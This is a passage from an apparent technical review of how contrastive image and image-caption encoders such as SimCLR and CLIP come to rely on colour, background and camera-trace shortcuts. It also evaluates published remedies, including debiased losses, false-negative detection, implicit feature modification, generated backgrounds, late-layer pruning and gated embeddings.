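| Random negatives | Run A | Run B |
| Hard negatives | Run C | Run D |

All four kinds of run would use the same network, augmentations, temperature and number of negatives. STL10 has labels for only a small part of its pictures, so a fully labelled collection such as CIFAR-10 would be better. Each kind of run would need about five repetitions with different starting weights, because a difference between two single runs could be due to chance.

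The anchors should be a random sample fixed in advance, for example 100 test pictures from each class. If the share of same-class neighbours has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across anchors, the average has a standard error of about 17 points for three anchors and about 1 point for 1,000. At every checkpoint, the program would rank the same full set of test pictures, without cropping or colour distortion. Checkpoints should be frequent in the first 50 epochs and can be sparser after that.

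Colour needs a number as well. A program could separate objects from backgrounds and calculate the overlap of two pictures' colour histograms for each part. The researchers could then fit a formula to the similarities of many pairs:

$$s = c_0 + c_1\,(\text{same class}) + c_2\,(\text{object colour overlap}) + c_3\,(\text{background colour overlap})$$

"Same class" is 1 or 0, and the constants c₁ to c₃ measure how much each property adds to similarity when the others stay the same. Hard negatives can change how widely the embeddings spread, so the similarities should first be put on a common scale, for example by dividing them by their standard deviation in each encoder. This formula includes yellow taxis and grey lorries, which the display of birds leaves out.

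In photographs, colour is correlated with many other properties, so the researchers would need to edit the pictures to isolate its effect. Yellow birds, for example, may belong to a few species that also share a shape. The researchers could turn the yellow bird blue while keeping its outline, texture and background, then rank the test pictures again. Blue objects should replace many of the yellow birds if colour determined the original ranking, while most of the neighbours should stay the same if shape did. Recolouring only the leaves would test the effect of the background, and passing the picture through the editing program without changing its colour would show how much the editing itself affects the ranking.

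Each run's colour score would be the change in neighbours after recolouring, averaged over anchors. The next table shows what different results would mean.

| Colour score after training | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Higher in C than in A, but no higher in D than in B | Hard negatives strengthen the colour shortcut because many share the anchor's class |
| Higher in C than in A, and in D than in B | Hard negatives strengthen it even when they come from other classes |
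| Lower in C than in A, and in D than in B | Hard negatives weaken it, as on Trifeature |
| About equal in all four | Reliance on colour comes from contrastive training in general |

The colour score could rise even if the encoder still represented class. To check whether it did, the researchers would fit a linear readout for class at each checkpoint, using the same vectors as the rankings. If the readout's accuracy rose and later fell while the colour score increased, the encoder would have lost class information it once had. If accuracy kept rising, colour would only have come to account for more of the distance between images.

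A university laboratory could run the experiment. Jiang and colleagues took about 20 hours on one graphics processor to train an encoder for 400 epochs, so 20 runs would take about 400 hours.

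## Colour and background in encoders trained on images and captions

Many widely used image encoders are trained on images with captions instead of pairs of views. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with accompanying text and released in 2021. Multimodal language models often use this type of encoder to process images.

### From a second view to a caption

CLIP has two networks. An image encoder f turns a picture x into a vector of length 1, and a text encoder g turns a caption c into another vector of the same size. In a batch of N captioned pictures, each picture serves as an anchor. Its own caption is the positive, and the other N − 1 captions are negatives. The loss for picture i is

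$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(f(x_i)\cdot g(c_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(f(x_i)\cdot g(c_j)/\tau)}$$

The program also calculates the loss with the roles reversed, so that each caption has to find its picture, and averages the two.

A second view of a photograph usually shares its colours, including those a caption would not mention. A caption contains only words, so a property of the picture lowers the loss only if it helps to predict them. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Bleeker, Hendriksen et al., 2024) gives the example of a photograph with two captions, "a couple of boats and a red car" and "a couple of boats and a car on a street". Recording the car's colour helps an encoder with the first caption, and recording the background helps with the second.

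Suppose the caption is just "a car on a street" and the negatives are "a car in a field", "a car in a garage" and "a dog on a beach". The table gives the loss if the model divides the probability equally among the captions it cannot rule out.

| What the image encoder records | Captions left | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 1.39 |
| The colour red | 4 | 1.39 |
| A car | 3 | 1.10 |
| A street | 1 | 0 |

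The background alone identifies the correct caption, while the car matches three captions. Colour doesn't help because none of the captions contains a colour word.

A background can also help match a picture to its caption when the caption doesn't mention the background. Polar bears often appear on snow, so the text encoder can learn to place "a polar bear" near snowy pictures. If 50 captions in a batch of 1,000 belong to snowy pictures, an image encoder that recorded only snow could lower the loss for those pictures from log 1,000 (6.9) to log 50 (3.9). It would need another feature to distinguish pictures of polar bears from other snowy pictures, such as those of skiers.

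Unlike SimCLR's loss, captions also give the encoder a direct reason to group pictures by class. Two photographs captioned "a bird" both move towards the same text vector. (If both are in one batch, each caption also counts as a negative for the other photograph, much like a same-class negative.)

### Planting numbers in pictures and captions

Bleeker and colleagues adapted the planted-feature experiments of Chen, Luo and Li to captions. They gave each photograph its own number, pasted it across the top in handwritten digits and added it to the end of all five of its captions. The number was unrelated to the scene, but it was enough to match every photograph with its captions.

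They fine-tuned CLIP on these pairs and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. They then removed the numbers and measured how often the text nearest to a picture was one of that picture's own captions. The table gives averages over three runs on the standard datasets Flickr30k and MS-COCO. The last two columns show the effect of two remedies.

| Collection and model | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With numbers and latent target decoding | With numbers and implicit feature modification |
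|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k, CLIP | 86.9% | 57.2% | 64.0% | 73.8% |
| Flickr30k, VSE++ | 52.6% | 0.1% | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| MS-COCO, CLIP | 63.8% | 13.6% | 18.9% | 23.4% |
| MS-COCO, VSE++ | 42.2% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

VSE++ learned almost nothing from the training pairs except the numbers. On test pairs without numbers, CLIP matched images and captions less accurately after fine-tuning than before, so it had lost information that it once used. Both models matched the test pairs perfectly when those pairs also contained numbers.

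Adding numbers to only the pictures or only the captions made little difference, so the digits did not simply hide the scene. When the researchers drew the numbers at random from a limited range, performance without the numbers fell further as the range grew.

The remedies only partly helped. Latent target decoding makes the model reconstruct the caption's meaning from its vector, so the text encoder cannot keep only the number. Implicit feature modification weakens whichever features the model is using to separate positives from negatives. It helped CLIP, which already had other features to use, but not VSE++.

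Bleeker and colleagues also offer a proof that contrastive training on several captions per picture never produces an image vector that contains all the information in the captions. Training on the street caption, for example, would remove the car's colour from the vector. The proof assumes that the encoder keeps only the information needed to match the current caption. Over a full pass through the data, however, the encoder is trained on both captions, and recording both the colour and the street could help it match them. The experiment does not settle this, because all five captions contained the same number. Bleeker and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much caption-specific information such models keep.

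The experiment shows that captions do not prevent suppression when an easy cue identifies each pair. Natural backgrounds identify pairs much less precisely, since thousands of captions can match a snowy background. Measuring their effect therefore requires ordinary photographs.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

CLIP can classify a picture without a trained classifier, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a polar bear", and the model picks the class whose text vector is nearest to the picture's vector.

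Early tests of this kind found a clear effect of background. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP on the Waterbirds pictures and found that it recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. For landbirds, the figures were 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built CounterAnimal, a test set of natural photographs from iNaturalist that shows 45 kinds of animal, each in a common and an uncommon setting. *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses the collection, gives the example of polar bears on grass. CLIP models of different designs, trained on different data, all did worse on the uncommon settings. Networks trained on ImageNet labels were less affected. Wang, Lin and colleagues also argue from theory that CLIP's loss gives no extra protection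 against relying on such cues. Larger models and better training data did help.

The comparison with ImageNet networks is less informative than it looks because CounterAnimal divides its pictures according to CLIP's own accuracy, as Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) point out in *Concept Regions Matter*. A test built around one model's failures tends to make that model look worse than others. Wang, Lin and colleagues had noted the opposite bias in earlier tests, which were built around the failures of ImageNet networks and so favoured CLIP.

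Agarwal and colleagues also questioned whether the backgrounds caused the errors. One standard CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones. To find the source of each error, they divided the picture into regions, hid one region at a time from the model and measured how far the similarity to the predicted class fell. They attributed an error to the background if the largest drops came from hiding regions outside the animal.

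By this measure, background caused 6.23% of the errors on easy pictures and 7.26% on hard ones. These errors affected about 2.0% of all easy pictures and 3.4% of all hard ones, so they account for only 1.4 points of the gap. About 60% of the errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

However, this method can miss errors caused by the absence of a usual background. Suppose that snow normally helps the model choose "polar bear". On grass, the model may choose another bear because there is no snow, but the regions that led to the wrong answer will all lie on the animal, so the error will not be counted.

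*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) avoids this problem by using masks to isolate the animal before classifying it. For two of the CLIP models tested, the gap between common and uncommon settings stayed at around 10% and 6%, so the animals in the uncommon group must be harder for these models for some other reason, such as pose or size. Together, the two replies give reason not to attribute the whole CounterAnimal gap to dependence on background.

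Changing the background of the same object gives more direct evidence. Agarwal and colleagues took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, including a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others.

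People who compared the edited objects with the originals rated how well the editing had preserved them at 4.86 out of 5 on average. The drop still probably overstates the effect of background. The baseline was the unedited photographs, so flaws introduced by editing also contribute to the drop. ImageNet-9 avoids this by comparing two sets of edited pictures.

### Dependence in the classifier and in the image encoder

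In zero-shot tests, dependence on background may come partly from the text encoder. If the text vector for "polar bear" lies close to the vectors of snowy pictures, CLIP will miss bears on grass even when the image encoder represents the animal well. An encoder trained only on images has no text vectors, so these results do not apply to it directly.

Results also depend on the classifier applied to the embeddings. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) orders the pictures in each class by how strongly they contain the class's usual cues, then compares accuracy at the two ends of the ranking. CLIP was markedly less robust with a linear classifier trained on ImageNet than with its zero-shot classifier, although the image encoder was the same. *From What to How* (2025) likewise found CLIP better than linear classifiers at telling real members of a class from pictures that contained only a misleading cue.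 CLIP did much worse with ambiguous words, such as "crane", and with writing in the picture.

In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) tested whether multimodal models, and then an image encoder alone, depend on background. For each kind of object, a language model suggested things that often appear with it, and a detector ranked photographs by how clearly they showed each of those things. The researchers then asked the multimodal models whether each photograph contained the object. Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but only 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse.

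On the MS-COCO photographs, the average gap between pictures with and without the strongest cue ranged from 10.5 points for Qwen3.5, released in 2026, to 20.4 for GPT-4o-mini. These gaps are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried many cues and kept the one with the largest gap. The largest gap from 16 random rankings was 8 to 11 points for the four models tested that way.

Hosseini and colleagues averaged the patch vectors from Qwen2-VL's image encoder for each picture. They trained a classifier on these averages for each of 15 ImageNet classes, leaving out the 100 pictures with the strongest cues and the 100 with the weakest. Accuracy was about 6 points higher on average on the pictures with strong cues than on those with weak cues. In a second comparison, the gap was 8.2 points, and picking the best cue cannot explain it because the ranking was fixed in advance.

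The encoder alone therefore causes some dependence, though the classifier still contributes. Larger training sets reduced the gap, which varied greatly between classes. The classes with large gaps in the encoder only partly matched those with large gaps in the full model (rank correlation of 0.48). Qwen2-VL's encoder is part of a larger multimodal model, so the result does not isolate the effect of contrastive training.

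### Camera traces

Compression, resizing and the camera also leave traces in the pixels that people cannot see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that these traces are related to what photographs show. Photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and exposure times differ between photographs of birds and photographs of kitchens. Like snow, a camera trace can therefore help to predict a caption.

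To test whether encoders use such traces, the researchers sorted captioned pictures from the web into 6,238 topics and built three training sets of 6.4 million pictures each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between camera settings and topics was strong in one set (0.396), natural in another (0.255) and weak in the third (0.166). The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on each set with CLIP's loss.

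The test used photographs of the same subjects taken with smartphones and digital cameras. For example, the encoder had to match a smartphone picture with a digital-camera picture of the same subject. The wrong answers came from smartphones in one version and from digital cameras in the other. An encoder that ignored the camera would do equally well on both versions.

The difference was consistently largest for the encoder trained on the strongest association. It tended to be smallest for the encoder trained on the weakest, which was also the best at recognising objects. How easily a classifier could identify the camera from the embeddings followed a less clear pattern. As with the yellow birds, an embedding can contain information that does not determine its similarity to other embeddings.

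Among existing encoders, those trained on captions were some of the most sensitive to these traces, along with a ConvNeXt network trained on labels. The DINO family, which learns by matching views, was less sensitive but still affected. Stojnić and colleagues attribute the difference to DINO's training, which has no captions or labels that the traces could help predict.

Another possible reason is that DINOv2's training augments images with colour changes, conversion to grey and blur. When Stojnić and colleagues added these augmentations to the training of a network on ImageNet labels, the effect of camera type on matching fell from 3.5 to 1.6 points, while object accuracy fell only from 78.2% to 77.3%.

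The comparison with DINO does not show how SimCLR or MoCo would behave, because DINO uses no negatives. In image-only contrastive training, both views come from one file and share its camera traces, while most negatives come from other cameras. The traces could therefore help the encoder match the two views even if they were unrelated to what the photographs showed. When the encoder is trained to match images with captions, the traces help only if they predict the words in the caption.

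### Changing one word in a caption

A model trained on ordinary captions can often ignore colour, because few of the other captions in a batch differ from the right one only in colour. Researchers can add a hard-negative caption that does, such as "a blue car" for a picture of a red car.

A false caption that differs from the true one only in colour makes colour necessary. A model that ignores colour gives both captions the same similarity to the picture, so its loss cannot fall below log 2 (0.69), however well it recognises cars. With ten such false captions, the limit is log 11 (2.40). A negative picture that shares the anchor's colour has the opposite effect, because colour does not help to tell the two pictures apart.

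In *FineGen*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a multimodal model to write one accurate description of each of 9,997 ImageNet photographs and ten false versions of it. Two thirds of the edits changed a colour, and the rest changed a material, pattern or transparency. They then fine-tuned CLIP and tested whether it could match a cropped object with the right description.

| Difficulty of the wrong descriptions | CLIP | Fine-tuned on FineGen |
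|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20.1% | 34.5% |
| Medium | 43.1% | 51.4% |
| Easy | 45.6% | 57.6% |
| Trivial | 75.8% | 76.1% |

The gain was largest on the hard descriptions, as expected if the model had learned to use finer details. But the results do not separate colour from the other properties. Kong and colleagues also used a special fine-tuning method and reported no run on the same pictures without the false captions, so the method and the accurate descriptions may explain part of the gain.

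An edited caption may still be true, as can happen when "a happy dog" is changed to "a playful dog". Training then pushes the picture away from a caption that fits it. This is the caption version of a same-class negative. A program given only the text cannot detect the problem, so in FineGen a second model compares each caption meant to be false with the picture, and a third rewrites any that fail this check.

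Human inspectors found 377 errors (3.3%) in 11,423 items from the finished collection. That count combines several kinds of mistake, including errors in the accurate descriptions, so the share of "false" captions that were true is unknown. Kong and colleagues did not report the error rate without the visual check, or train a model on unchecked captions, so the benefit of the check is unclear. They acknowledge that the checking model may have blind spots, which would pass into the data.

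A model may also learn to recognise edited captions by their wording. If every false caption sounds slightly odd, the text encoder can separate them from the true ones without using the picture, and the image encoder need not learn colour. For example, "a blue banana" is easy to identify as false because the text alone makes it unlikely.

The best evidence for this effect comes from text search rather than images. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to match questions with documents, using both real negatives and negatives generated by a language model. Each generated negative had slightly more weight in the loss than a real one early in training, but only about 0.5% as much by the end. Training on the mixture gave scores 0.5 to 3.6 points lower than training on real negatives alone on three of four tests, and 0.5 points higher on the fourth.

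Zhang, Tang and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to recognise a document's source instead of its relevance. Many of the written documents had also drifted off topic, which would have made them easy to reject as irrelevant. Captions with a single changed word carry fewer traces of their source than whole documents do. FineGen reduces the risk further by having a model write the accurate descriptions too, keeping the rest of each sentence unchanged and rejecting implausible combinations. But Kong and colleagues did not test whether a model could pick out the false captions without seeing the picture.

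In image-only training, the closest equivalent of "a blue car" is a recoloured copy of the anchor photograph. Xiao, Wang and colleagues used such copies as negatives in the separate colour space described earlier. They could not simply have added them as negatives to SimCLR's ordinary loss, because SimCLR's colour distortion already produces recoloured copies that count as positives. The encoder would have had to place the same kind of picture both near the anchor and far from it.

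## Ways to keep class features in the representation

Distorting colours and matching the backgrounds of negatives require researchers to know the unwanted cue in advance. Other methods change how training treats same-class negatives, how the loss scores each pair, or how the encoder produces its embeddings. Many of these work without knowing the cue, though some need labels instead.

### Correcting for same-class negatives without finding them

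The debiased loss of Chuang and colleagues does not identify which negatives share the anchor's class. Suppose that a share π of all pictures belongs to that class. The average of exp(s/τ) over all pictures is then a mixture of two averages:

$$A_{\text{all}} = \pi A_{\text{same}} + (1-\pi) A_{\text{other}}$$

Only A_other, the average over pictures of other classes, should count against the encoder. Rearranging gives A_other = (A_all − πA_same)/(1 − π). The batch provides an estimate of A_all, and the anchor's own positive stands in for A_same. With m negatives, the loss becomes

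$$\ell_{\text{debiased}} = -\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + mG}, \qquad G = \max\left\{\frac{1}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{s_i/\tau} - \pi e^{s^+/\tau}\right),\; e^{-1/\tau}\right\}$$

The floor, exp(−1/τ), is the lowest value an average of these exponentials can have. It keeps the subtraction from leaving a negative number inside the logarithm.

Suppose that π is 0.1, τ is 0.5 and the positive has a similarity of 0.9 to the anchor. A tenth of the negatives are other birds with a similarity of 0.6, and the rest have a similarity of 0. The true value of A_other is 1, but the formula gives 0.70. The formula subtracts too much because the positive comes from the anchor's own photograph and so resembles the anchor more than another bird does.

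The correction also does not change the balance between colour and class for a single anchor. If r is the sum of the negatives' exponentials divided by the positive's, the ordinary loss is log(1 + r) and, above the floor, the debiased loss is log(1 + (r − πm)/(1 − π)). Both depend on the similarities only through r, so they push the embeddings in the same direction and differ only in the size of the step. When the anchor is a yellow bird, for example, a crow's share of the push is the same under both losses, and so is a yellow taxi's.

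The steps grow most for anchors whose positive is already much closer than their negatives. At the floor, the loss stops pushing negatives away. These two effects probably explain the gains Chuang and colleagues measured. SimCLR gained 4.26 points on STL10, and another contrastive method rose from 73.58% to 74.6% on ImageNet-100. Using more views of the anchor's photograph to estimate A_same helped further. On STL10, the resulting encoder beat ordinary SimCLR even when SimCLR trained for 50% longer.

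Chuang and colleagues use one value of π for every picture, although a common class needs a larger correction than a rare one. *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) lets the value vary between samples. *I-Con* (2025) argues that after the subtraction, the candidates' shares no longer form a probability distribution. Instead of subtracting, it adds uncertainty to the target, so that the positive is no longer the only right answer.

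### Finding and cancelling same-class negatives

Huynh and colleagues try to use extra views of the anchor's photograph to identify negatives of the same class as the anchor. If the anchor shows a dog's head, a crop of another dog's fur may look unlike the anchor but resemble a different crop of the first dog.

1. Make several extra views of the anchor's photograph, for example eight.
2. Calculate the similarity of each negative to each of these views.
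3. Keep the highest similarity as the negative's score.
4. Treat the few negatives with the highest scores as showing the anchor's class.

Training can then leave these negatives out of the loss (elimination) or treat them as additional positives (attraction). On ImageNet, SimCLR reached 66.41% accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 67.43% when elimination was added and 68.16% when attraction was added. Attraction depends more on correct detection. Without the extra views, attraction lowered accuracy, while elimination still raised it.

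With true labels in place of detected matches, accuracy rose by 8.18 points. That is far more than the 0.6 points Cai and colleagues gained on ImageNet by removing same-class negatives at MoCo-v2's temperature. Most of the difference probably comes from using labels to choose positives, which directly trains the encoder to represent images of two different dogs similarly.

In *Incremental False Negative Detection for Contrastive Learning*, Chen, Hung and colleagues (2021) use k-means, a standard clustering method, to group the embeddings of the whole collection after every epoch. They treat two pictures in the same cluster as sharing a class. They repeat the clustering with 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 clusters because nobody knows the right number of classes in an unlabelled collection.

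Early clusters are unreliable, so the method at first accepts only the most confident assignments, where a picture lies close to one cluster's centre and far from the others. The accepted share rises steadily from zero to 100% during training. With elimination, ImageNet accuracy after 200 epochs was 69.7%, compared with 67.5% for MoCo-v2. Clustering took 3.5 of the 60 training hours.

Chen, Hung and colleagues also report that same-class negatives do more harm in datasets with more classes, which seems to contradict the simple model of class and colour described earlier. But they measured the harm by comparing SimCLR with a method that uses labels to choose positives as well as negatives. The label-chosen positives may therefore explain why the gap between the two methods grows with the number of classes.

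### When the encoder judges class by colour

Detection relies on the encoder it is meant to improve, which Huynh and colleagues call a "chicken-and-egg problem". The problem is worst when the encoder uses a shortcut. Suppose that, in the earlier collection with ten equally common classes and ten equally common colours, the method removes every negative that matches a yellow bird on the feature the encoder represents.

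| Encoder represents | Negatives removed | Share of these that are birds | Partial matches left in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only colour | Yellow birds, yellow taxis | 10% | Crows |
| Only class | Yellow birds, crows | 100% | Yellow taxis |

With the colour encoder, detection is no better than chance. Detection removes the taxis, which would have encouraged the encoder to use shape, and keeps the crows, which discourage it from using class features. Attraction would be even worse, because the loss would pull the bird towards the taxis. In both rows, detection strengthens whichever feature the encoder already uses.

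Real encoders evidently capture more than colour, since by the end of training about 40% of the negatives that Huynh and colleagues' method selected shared the anchor's class, compared with 0.1% by chance. However, the highest-scoring negatives probably resemble the anchor in colour and background too. In the simple model, the crow affects the balance between class and colour, while another yellow bird does not, but the crow is the kind of same-class negative that the method is most likely to miss.

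Accepting clusters gradually solves only part of the problem, because a tight cluster of yellow pictures would also count as confident. Waiting therefore helps only if the encoder moves towards class features without the correction. Neither detection study measured how well a readout could identify colour or how much accuracy depended on background, so their gains in classification do not show that the shortcuts weakened.

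### Using labels to choose hard negatives

Labels remove the circularity. Two of the researchers who found the cluster of yellow birds later joined others to combine labels with hard-negative sampling. Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, draw negatives with probability

$$q(x^-\mid x) \propto \mathbb{1}[\text{class of } x^- \neq \text{class of } x]\; e^{\beta s/\tau}\, p(x^-)$$

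The first factor is 1 for pictures from other classes and 0 for pictures from the anchor's class. The rest is the β rule described earlier. They trained ResNet-50 encoders for 200 epochs at τ = 0.5 and measured accuracy with a linear readout, choosing the best of five values of β.

| Training | STL10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, random negatives | 64.4% | 89.2% | 64.0% | 53.4% |
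| No labels, hard negatives | 67.8% | 90.4% | 67.8% | 56.2% |
| Labels, random negatives | 68.3% | 93.5% | 71.7% | 62.1% |
| Labels, hard negatives | 72.5% | 94.0% | 75.1% | 65.4% |

In the table, hard negatives help about as much with labels (0.5 to 4.2 points) as without them (1.2 to 3.8 points). Labels exclude same-class negatives, so the similar gains suggest that these negatives did not cancel much of the benefit of hard negatives. However, the runs with labels also used them to choose positives, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing same-class negatives. The high temperature may have limited the harm from same-class negatives.

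Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, with very many negatives, the hard-negative loss without labels is at least as high as the one with labels, provided that hard negatives from the anchor's class are on average at least as close to the anchor as the other hard negatives are. The loss with labels excludes these same-class negatives, which lowers the average exponentiated similarity and therefore the loss. On CIFAR-100, over 95% of anchors met the condition.

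One suggested explanation for why hard negatives help even without labels is that reducing the higher loss limits the lower one. But this limit does not guarantee that the encoder represents class. If colour and class were unrelated, an encoder that represented only colour would have the same average for both groups, and the two losses would be equal.

### Implicit feature modification

Implicit feature modification, Robinson and colleagues' remedy for shortcut solutions, changes only the loss. It calculates the highest loss possible if every positive and negative embedding can move by up to ε.

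1. The loss rises when a negative becomes more similar to the anchor or the positive becomes less similar.
2. Moving a negative's vector by δ changes its dot product with the anchor's vector v by v·δ. Since v has length 1, a move of length ε can add at most ε, and the move εv does so.
3. In the same way, moving the positive by −εv lowers its dot product with the anchor by ε, the largest possible reduction.

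The highest possible loss is therefore the ordinary one with ε taken from the positive's score and added to every negative's:

$$\ell_\epsilon = -\log\frac{e^{(s^+-\epsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+-\epsilon)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{(s_i+\epsilon)/\tau}}$$

Training minimises the average of this loss and the original, (ℓ + ℓ_ε)/2. For the example with a positive at 0.8 and negatives at 0.6 and 0, the original loss at τ = 0.5 was 0.63. With ε = 0.1, the scores become 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1, the modified loss is 0.83, and the average is 0.73. The method needs no labels or masks and almost no extra computation.

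Robinson and colleagues say the change removes the features the encoder currently uses to separate the positive from the negatives. To illustrate, they moved the embedding of a car photograph away from its anchor and looked up the nearest real photograph at each step. After a small move, the nearest photograph showed another car with a similar pose and colour, and after a large move it showed a different type of vehicle in another pose and colour.

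The formula has no term specific to colour or any other feature. In terms of the ratio r, the modified loss is log(1 + e^(2ε/τ)r), so for a single anchor its gradient again points in the same direction as that of the ordinary loss. For anchors that the encoder already separates well, the gradient is larger than the ordinary one, by a factor of up to 1.5 at τ = 0.5 and 55 at τ = 0.05 when ε is 0.1. An encoder that has separated a yellow bird from its negatives by colour therefore still receives a noticeable gradient, which may lead it to add other features.

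The best evidence for this comes from Trifeature. Robinson and colleagues trained encoders with ε = 0.1 at three temperatures, with three runs at each. Linear readouts of colour, shape and texture improved at every temperature, whereas lowering the temperature or raising β had improved shape and texture but worsened colour.

On ImageNet-100, MoCo-v2's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1% at ε = 0.05, averaged over five runs. The gain was 0.5 points at ε = 0.1 and 0.3 at ε = 0.2. Across eight combinations of dataset and method, training on the average of the two losses scored higher than training on the modified loss alone (76.0%) or the ordinary loss alone (75.9%).

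The method also helped on medical images from a study of chronic lung disease, where a linear readout explained 0.615 of the variation in a breathing measurement, up from 0.566. These later tests did not separate shortcuts from other features, so only the Trifeature result shows directly that the method reduces suppression. With numbers planted in pictures and captions, the method helped CLIP but not the model trained from scratch.

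### Placing the same object in generated scenes

Image generators can now create backgrounds that appear in no photograph in the collection. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) use automatic detection and segmentation to cut out each object, then generate four new backgrounds for it. A bird might appear by an ocean, a misty lake, a mountain and a forest. Two of these pictures form a positive pair, so the background no longer helps to match them.

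They tested the method on Waterbirds, where only 240 of the 4,756 training pictures show a bird against the less usual background for its type. The main score is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on the new pairs for ten epochs, then fine-tuned it using labels for both bird type and background with GroupDRO, which gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss.

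| Training | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training with labels | 70.8% |
| GroupDRO on the original pictures | 91.6% |
| Generated pictures and GroupDRO, no contrastive stage | 89.6% |
| Full method | 92.5% |

The contrastive stage added 2.9 points. But the full method beat GroupDRO on the original pictures by only 0.9 points, less than the variation between GroupDRO runs, so most of the improvement over ordinary training did not require generated backgrounds. The advantage was larger on MetaShift, a small set of pictures of cats and dogs in different settings. Worst-group accuracy there was 81.7%, compared with 67.1% for GroupDRO and 78.3% for the best competing method.

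The method does little to stop the model from relying on an object's own colour. Both pictures in a pair contain the same cut-out bird, and the augmentations are light, so the model can match the pictures by the bird's yellow plumage as easily as by the outline of its wing.

### Pruning the late layers

Hamidieh and colleagues tested their method, LateTVG, by pretraining an encoder from random weights without labels. The full encoder processes one view of each image, and the other view goes through a pruned copy, in which the smallest weights in the late layers are set to zero. Training then brings the two embeddings together, so the encoder cannot rely on features that pruning removes.

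The researchers expect this to help because late layers hold high-level features, including unwanted ones, and because pruning tends to harm performance most on rare examples. A waterbird on land would then produce a larger mismatch between the two embeddings and so influence training more. They did not test this hypothesis separately.

The worst-group accuracies come from a linear readout trained on images in which the unwanted cue did not predict the class. Building this balanced set required labels, although pretraining did not.

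| Dataset | SimCLR | SimCLR with LateTVG | SimSiam | SimSiam with LateTVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 76.7% | 82.2% | 77.5% | 83.1% |
| Coloured MNIST | 81.7% | 83.8% | 80.7% | 83.1% |
| MetaShift | 45.5% | 59.3% | 42.3% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10 with an added cue | 36.5% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 61.4% |
| Waterbirds | 43.8% | 55.4% | 48.3% | 56.3% |

LateTVG improved every score, but SimCLR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still only 55.4%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two kinds of bird. Balancing the groups in the pretraining data was much less reliable. For SimSiam, three balancing methods changed worst-group accuracy by −0.3 to +3.0 points on Waterbirds and lowered it by 8 to 19 points on the altered CIFAR-10.

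Another test on Waterbirds suggests that LateTVG helps by making background harder to read from the embeddings, rather than by making the kind of bird much easier to read. Hamidieh and colleagues trained classifiers on the embeddings to distinguish groups of images. For groups with the same kind of bird but different backgrounds, LateTVG raised the error from 9.4% to 13.5%. For groups with different kinds of bird but the same background, the error hardly changed, from 44.9% to 44.6%.

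### Gating common features

Cui, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning*, try to make individual numbers in the embedding correspond to recognisable features. They build on an existing method that allows no negative numbers, so two pictures are similar only if some of the same numbers are positive in both. Pictures of a bird and an aeroplane can then be similar because a number for blue sky is positive in both. Training raises that number to match two views of the bird and lowers it to separate the bird from the aeroplane.

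BayesNCL adds a small network that selects which numbers in each picture's representation to keep. BayesNCL sets the others to zero before calculating the contrastive loss, and adds a penalty for keeping too many. The method uses no labels or masks, and relies on the idea that very common features are unhelpful.

The table gives results for ResNet-18 encoders trained on ImageNet-100. Consistency measures how far each active number belongs to a single class.

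| Method | Accuracy of linear readout | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive learning | 68.31% | 1.00 |
| Non-negative embeddings | 69.63% | 14.93 |
| BayesNCL | 70.44% | 36.14 |

With BayesNCL, consistency more than doubled and accuracy rose by 0.8 points over the non-negative method. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy was nearly the same with and without the gates. A linear readout identified the background of Waterbirds pictures with 93.38% accuracy with the gates and 93.33% without them, so the encoder kept its information about backgrounds. BayesNCL therefore seems to separate background from class features more than it removes background. Cui and colleagues did not test whether classification depended less on the background.

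Their theoretical explanation is weaker than the measurements. According to their theorem, the gate for a feature that is active in a share u of all pictures closes if

$$\gamma\, u(1-u) < \lambda \log(1/\rho)$$

where γ is a constant related to the temperature, λ is the strength of the penalty and ρ is the share of gates expected to be open. The left side is small when u is near 1, so a feature found in almost every picture disappears. But it is equally small when u is near 0. With 100 equally common classes, a feature that marked one class would have u(1 − u) = 0.0099, while a blue sky in 30% of pictures would have 0.21. Taken literally, the rule would discard the class feature first. The higher consistency suggests that trained gates do not behave this way, so the theorem probably does not explain their success.

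### Tests on supervised classifiers

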